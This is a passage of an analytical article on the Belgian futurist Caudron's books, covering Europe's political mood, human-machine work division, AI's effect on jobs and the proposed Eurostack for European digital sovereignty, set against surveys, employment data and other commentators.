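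This is the strongest part of his argument. A coalition that agrees only on what to abolish will split as soon as it has to build something, and in the meantime people still need courts and hospitals. Caudron doesn't dismiss the protesters as ignorant, and he wants politicians to take their insecurity seriously and look for solutions in a pragmatic centre. However, his evidence for the public mood comes largely from his own circle. In the Eurobarometer survey of spring 2025, 52 percent of respondents said they tended to trust the EU, the highest level since 2007. This weakens his claim that nobody likes the system any more, but it supports his belief that Europe has an opportunity.

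In the third part, he sets out how Europe could use it. He argues that Europe should concentrate on "transition" sectors, which have to change anyway, and try to lead the change. His examples are energy and defence, then food and farming, mobility and housing. Mobility and housing were also part of the Metastorm, but here he treats them as industries in which Europe can compete. He also wants Europe to build its own versions of strategic digital platforms, create "innovation shelters" that help new products reach the market, and find more capital for young companies.

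The choice of sectors is reasonable, because Europe will have to spend heavily on them anyway. But a large need at home doesn't guarantee leadership abroad. Europe has installed solar panels on a large scale and still buys most of them from China. In defence, a further difficulty is that funding depends largely on national governments' willingness to spend more. Only 150 billion of the 800 billion euros that the European Commission hoped to mobilise with its plan of March 2025 was to come from EU loans. Caudron asks whether a continent with so many languages, markets and cultures can ever act as one. He answers, more as encouragement than as argument, that perhaps not everything has to be in perfect order, as long as Europeans believe that a different course is possible with the talent and money they have.

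### Did the world take the negative path?

*The World Is Round* described possible positive and negative outcomes. In 2025 Caudron wrote that the world had, for now, taken the negative path. He blamed social media echo chambers and extreme individualism for explosive discontent that had led voters to trust dubious leaders with simple promises.

The admission is unusually candid for a professional optimist, but it doesn't show that he forecasts well, because he had described both a good and a bad outcome and was bound to be right about one of them. In the same book, he lists falling crime in the United States, safer air travel and declining global poverty as signs of progress, and argues that the media make people think the world is worse than it is. He sees deterioration mainly in politics and trust. That is still a serious setback for the 2019 plan, which depended on less polarisation and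 a shared vision.

Caudron says someone in his audiences always objects that upheaval is nothing new, citing the Cuban missile crisis, the oil shocks or the banking crisis of 2008. He agrees, but replies that today's threats arrive together and reinforce each other, and that climate change and AI have no real precedent. His point about climate change and AI is stronger than his point about simultaneous threats, since the 1970s also combined an energy crisis, inflation, unemployment and the Cold War. He would have to compare the two periods in detail to show that crises reinforce each other more now, but he offers mostly his own impression. He calls himself a "meta generalist", neither an economist nor a historian, and invites expert readers to rework his assumptions.

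Independent reviews that might take up the invitation are hard to find. The publisher, LannooCampus, prints an endorsement of the English edition of *Fuck the System* by Bart Becks, a technology entrepreneur and board member of the European Innovation Council, who praises the book for linking ambition with action. Becks knows the field, but the council exists to fund the kind of European innovation that Caudron wants more of. *The World Is Round* has a better claim to outside recognition. In March 2020 The Banking Scene, which had booked Caudron as a speaker, reported that the book had been nominated for the Dutch management book prize. According to Wristers, it won. Even a win would not show that the book's picture of 2030 was accurate.

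## Views on AI, work and Europe's dependence on foreign technology

Caudron was writing about AI three years before ChatGPT was released. In *The World Is Round*, he lists AI among the things that make people feel insecure, along with jobs, pensions, care, mobility, housing and the climate. He also says it is changing work, as are robots, flexible contracts and an ageing workforce.

### Man Machine Collaboration

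Caudron's answer in that book is Man Machine Collaboration, a model for dividing tasks between people and automated systems. The book has sections on levels of automation, a "necessary trusted service level" and human intervention as a "differentiator", a way for a company to stand out from its competitors. The publisher's sample includes only the headings of these sections, not his definitions.

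Levels of automation are an older idea. In 1978 the American engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten of them, from a computer that gives no help to one that decides everything without human input. Carmakers use a similar scale for self-driving cars. Such scales help managers consider how much of each task a machine should do and who checks the result, instead of asking whether it will take over a job.

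Human contact can be a good selling point, but it doesn't protect many jobs. Suppose 100 people at a call centre answer 10,000 calls a week, and software takes over 80 percent of the calls. If the company gives each of the remaining 2,000 callers twice as much time, it needs 40 people. Its service may be better than before, but 60 jobs are gone. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to any company that automates most of its routine work and keeps people for the rest.

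### From one force among many to an "AI-Shock"

By 2023, AI had become one of Caudron's main concerns. In the Dutch edition of *Fuck the System* (LannooCampus, 2025), he explains that he considers AI unprecedented because it has developed faster than the internet, social media, mobile apps, virtual reality or blockchain, all of which he saw arrive during his career. He dates the current generation of AI to 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

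Caudron expects AI to affect the economy and employment, possibly drastically. He also thinks the loss of faith in institutions is weakening the collective will society needs to get through such a change.

His sense of speed is in tension with his admission, in the English edition of *Fuck the System* (Caudron, 2026), that digital disruption often had a limited effect. Uber shook up taxis and Netflix film and television, but they changed little outside their own sectors. He estimates that a disruption takes about twenty years, so the one that began with ChatGPT would last until about 2042. He evidently thinks AI is different, and he may be right, but companies can be slow to adopt a technology even when it improves quickly, as he had found with digitisation.

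Caudron's 2025 book has a four-page section on AI, robots, the "economic singularity" and the end of democracy. The book's sample doesn't include this section, so only the title shows how he connects these topics. According to Futurism's *New Futurist Fear*, the engineer Kevin Morris uses "economic singularity" for the moment when robots and AI surpass people's abilities at work. Morris worries about who could still afford what the machines produce. Caudron may define the term differently.

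The Belgian philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh also sees a threat to democracy. He told Hulstaert (2026), in *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren* ("Europe should not try to copy Silicon Valley"), that a few billionaires largely determine our future. Caudron has a similar concern about the owners of American technology companies, and one of his section titles mentions "techno-feudalism" as a future form of government.

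Two of Caudron's current keynotes deal with AI. The Next Speaker's short descriptions of them list subjects but no conclusions. "Mastering the AI-Shock" is meant for boards and executive teams and covers personal life, business and society. "The Future of Work" draws on his experience in the human resources sector and covers AI along with geopolitical tension, the return of industry and the demand for flexibility.

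The published extracts from his books and the descriptions of his talks contain no view on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or on people losing control of AI systems.

### AI and jobs

Vincent Ginis, a professor of mathematics, physics and AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, goes further than Caudron's 2019 model. In an interview with the university, he predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have a "profound and all-encompassing" effect on the labour market. He defines AGI as AI that can do any cognitive task at a computer screen at least as well as a human, and he thinks it already exists for office work, though not for physical work. He argues that earlier industrial revolutions automated tasks, whereas AGI automates the person who performs them.

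If he is right, Man Machine Collaboration may describe only a transition. A manager can divide tasks between an employee and a machine as long as the employee does some of them better or more cheaply. Once the machine is better at all of them, the manager has reason to keep the employee only if customers want a person or someone has to take responsibility.

But Ginis doesn't expect all office work to disappear. He says understanding context, coordinating with colleagues and taking responsibility will remain human work. He sees a future for programmers as go-betweens who fit AI into most organisations' tangled processes. His students could watch a calculus course online, yet they come to class, partly for the human contact. That is close to Caudron's idea of human intervention as a differentiator.

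Ginis also explains why the same technology may destroy jobs in one occupation and not in another. A baker who can bake a hundred times more bread will run out of customers. Demand for news is also limited, because readers have only so much time. Demand for software or medical diagnostic tools may grow much further, so there could still be plenty of work even if production gets cheaper. Ginis considers the jobs of plumbers and nurses fairly safe, and wants an urgent debate about a guaranteed minimum income. Caudron included a section on "the income debate" in 2019, but the sample doesn't show which side he took.

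Employment figures from late 2026 show pressure on some occupations but no collapse. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) put American unemployment at 4.0 percent, although hiring had stalled. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers normally lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman sees AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the tech industry. It also estimates that data centre construction has 319,000 more jobs than the earlier trend would have produced.

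The layoff count is a poor measure of AI's total effect on jobs. A chief executive may blame AI for cuts that have more to do with weak sales, and a company can shrink without announcing layoffs if it stops recruiting graduates. Ginis mentions forecasts that half of all entry-level office jobs could disappear within years, which would show up first as fewer vacancies. The stalled hiring fits that concern, but an ordinary slowdown would look the same. For now, the figures fit a gradual change in particular occupations better than the automation of whole professions. They can't settle the dispute, because Ginis is talking about the coming years and Caudron gave no number to check.

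### The Digital Eurostack

In the English edition, Caudron says that Europeans live on American social media and that their companies run almost entirely on American clouds and applications. He fears that Europe could become a "digital colony" of the United States or China, and considers this a greater risk than Europe's dependence on foreign energy or its weak common defence.

Caudron's solution to Europe's dependence on foreign technology is the Eurostack, a plan for European-controlled technology from raw materials to AI. He credits the idea to Francesca Bria, an Italian innovation economist who was Barcelona's chief technology officer from 2015 to 2019 and made the city less dependent on American and Chinese suppliers. Caudron describes the plan as an example of "copy-back", his term for building European versions of strategic foreign platforms. He also has a chapter on a "Media Eurostack",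 which includes a proposal for European social networks and builds on his older interest in broadcasting and the press.

The plan has seven layers, each dependent on those below it. The table's first two columns follow Caudron's description, and the third gives Europe's position in 2026.

| Layer, from the bottom up | What it covers | Europe's position |
|---|---|---|
| Resources, energy and water | Critical metals, electricity, cooling | Depends on China for most rare earths |
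| Chips | Processors, memory, graphics cards | Leads in chipmaking machines but doesn't make the most advanced AI chips |
| Networks | Fibre, 5G, undersea cables | Strong, with Nokia and Ericsson |
| Devices | Phones, computers, cars, smart meters | Strong in cars and industrial equipment, weak in phones and computers |
| Cloud | Computing and storage in data centres | American companies dominate |
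| Software | Operating systems, applications, security | Strong in business software, weak in operating systems |
| Data and AI | Data and AI models | Behind the United States and China |

Caudron exaggerates when he writes that Europe has no microchips, cloud or applications of its own. Infineon and NXP make chips, OVHcloud runs data centres and SAP sells business software worldwide. Foreign chipmakers also depend on Europe for machines. The Innovator reports that the Dutch company ASML builds the only machines that can etch the most advanced chips, and that they cost more than 380 million dollars each. The cloud is a better example of his point, since Synergy Research Group put European providers' share of their home market at about 15 percent in 2025.

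The case for the Eurostack rests on security as well as business. The VUB research centre CSDS (2025) considers it rational for the EU to cut ties that any great power could use against it, given the threat from Russia, China's support for Russia and uncertain relations with Washington. The American think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) expects the Eurostack to reduce dependence on foreign cloud and chip companies. Bria writes in *The EuroStack* that sovereignty is meaningless without the industry, communications and resources to support it.

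In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). Customers got them back on 1 July. In *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, Max von Thun treats the restriction on overseas access as an early sign of what Europe could lose. A European hospital or bank that relied on those models would have had to replace them at once, however good its relationship with the supplier.

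### Cost and lost time

The 2025 Eurostack report by Bria, Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone estimated that the plan would cost about 300 billion euros over ten years, or 30 billion a year. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested roughly 400 billion dollars in 2025, much of it in data centres for AI. Caudron mentions Stargate, the American project for which companies such as OpenAI and Oracle announced 500 billion dollars. Europe can't match this spending across seven layers at once.

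An earlier, smaller attempt to build large European cloud companies failed. The Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations says in *Europe's tech compass is starting to point north* that it had too little money, talent and experience. The think tank wants the EU to stop trying to create its own champions in a fragmented market and to find a coherent European approach to AI. Caudron also worries about fragmentation. He expects defence budgets to help pay for the Eurostack but fears that the money will arrive in a scattered, "typically European" way.

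Some critics fear that protection would make matters worse. *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario from 2026, follows a young European Commission official as Europe falls behind in AI. In the story, a 2027 law requires public bodies to use European cloud and AI services. As von Thun recounts, these services are inferior, damage Europe's competitiveness and expose it to cyberattacks. He objects that the story treats every attempt at independence as doomed. A scenario can't prove that such a law would fail, but it does identify a real drawback of reducing dependence on America this way, since a hospital that has to use weaker security software is easier to hack.

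The scenario's main remedy is to build more American infrastructure in Europe, faster. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Europe 2031: a response and call for open-ended inquiry*, objects that this would lock in Europe's dependence for decades. The seven layers help explain why. A data centre in Ireland may use European land, electricity and water, but if its chips, cloud software and AI models are American, the US government can still restrict most of what makes it useful.

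Lost time will be hardest to make up in chips. The EU wanted a fifth of world production by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission expected only 11.7 percent. Bernardo Kastrup, who runs the Dutch AI chip start-up Euclyd, is more hopeful. He argues in IO+'s *Europe's last realistic chance in the AI race* that Europe could have its own AI hardware before 2030, at least for government, defence, finance and critical infrastructure. He points to research at imec in Belgium and CEA-Leti in France, and thinks Europe mainly lacks coordination and ambition. Kastrup would benefit from the investment he calls for, but his target is more realistic than independence for the whole economy.

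Caudron's best argument for the Eurostack is that Europe should be able to fall back on its own systems in an emergency. It is a limited argument, because a fallback has to keep tax offices, hospitals and payments running, which it can do without matching the best American products. Cloud services and AI models are also more urgent than chips, because a supplier can cut them off overnight, while a chip keeps working after its maker stops deliveries. Europe could therefore start with cloud, software and AI for essential services and take longer over chips. That would cost far less than copying everything, but it would fall short of the complete, independent ecosystem Caudron describes.

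It would also partly answer Coeckelbergh's objection to copying Silicon Valley. Bria wants to combine technological sovereignty with democratic control, so a European cloud wouldn't need the same owners or business model as an American one. "Copy-back" is an unfortunate name, because it suggests Europe only has to reproduce what others have built.

### European AI in late 2026

Caudron devotes three pages of the 2025 book to whether the AI race is already over, and four to a European AI device, which he labels "a crazy idea". The sample gives only the headings of both sections. Europe is clearly behind at the frontier. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). All three companies are American. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese.

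Europe's best-known AI developer is the French company Mistral, in which ASML invested 1.3 billion euros in 2025. Mistral calls on Europe to create demand for home-grown AI and says that controlling its own AI and infrastructure is "not optional". Mistral would profit directly from such a policy, but the problem it has identified is real. A subsidised model that nobody buys won't outlast the subsidy.

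CFG's *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* describes Europe as behind in computing power, capital and talent, but welcomes InvestAI, an EU initiative to mobilise 200 billion euros. Of this, 20 billion is for "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. These will add computing capacity under European control, but for now most of their chips will probably have to come from the American company Nvidia.

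Governments have also begun to cooperate on software. In *Achieving Digital Sovereignty in Europe*, Le Pape cites a declaration in which EU member states promised to reduce their dependence on a few global platforms, and a consortium for shared digital infrastructure that started in December 2025. She considers open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, an essential part of the solution. Using it is cheaper for Europe than building everything from scratch. A government that runs an open AI model on its own computers, whether French or Chinese, can keep using it even if the developer withdraws later versions. The government would still depend on others for improvements, and would have to check a foreign model for security flaws and political bias.
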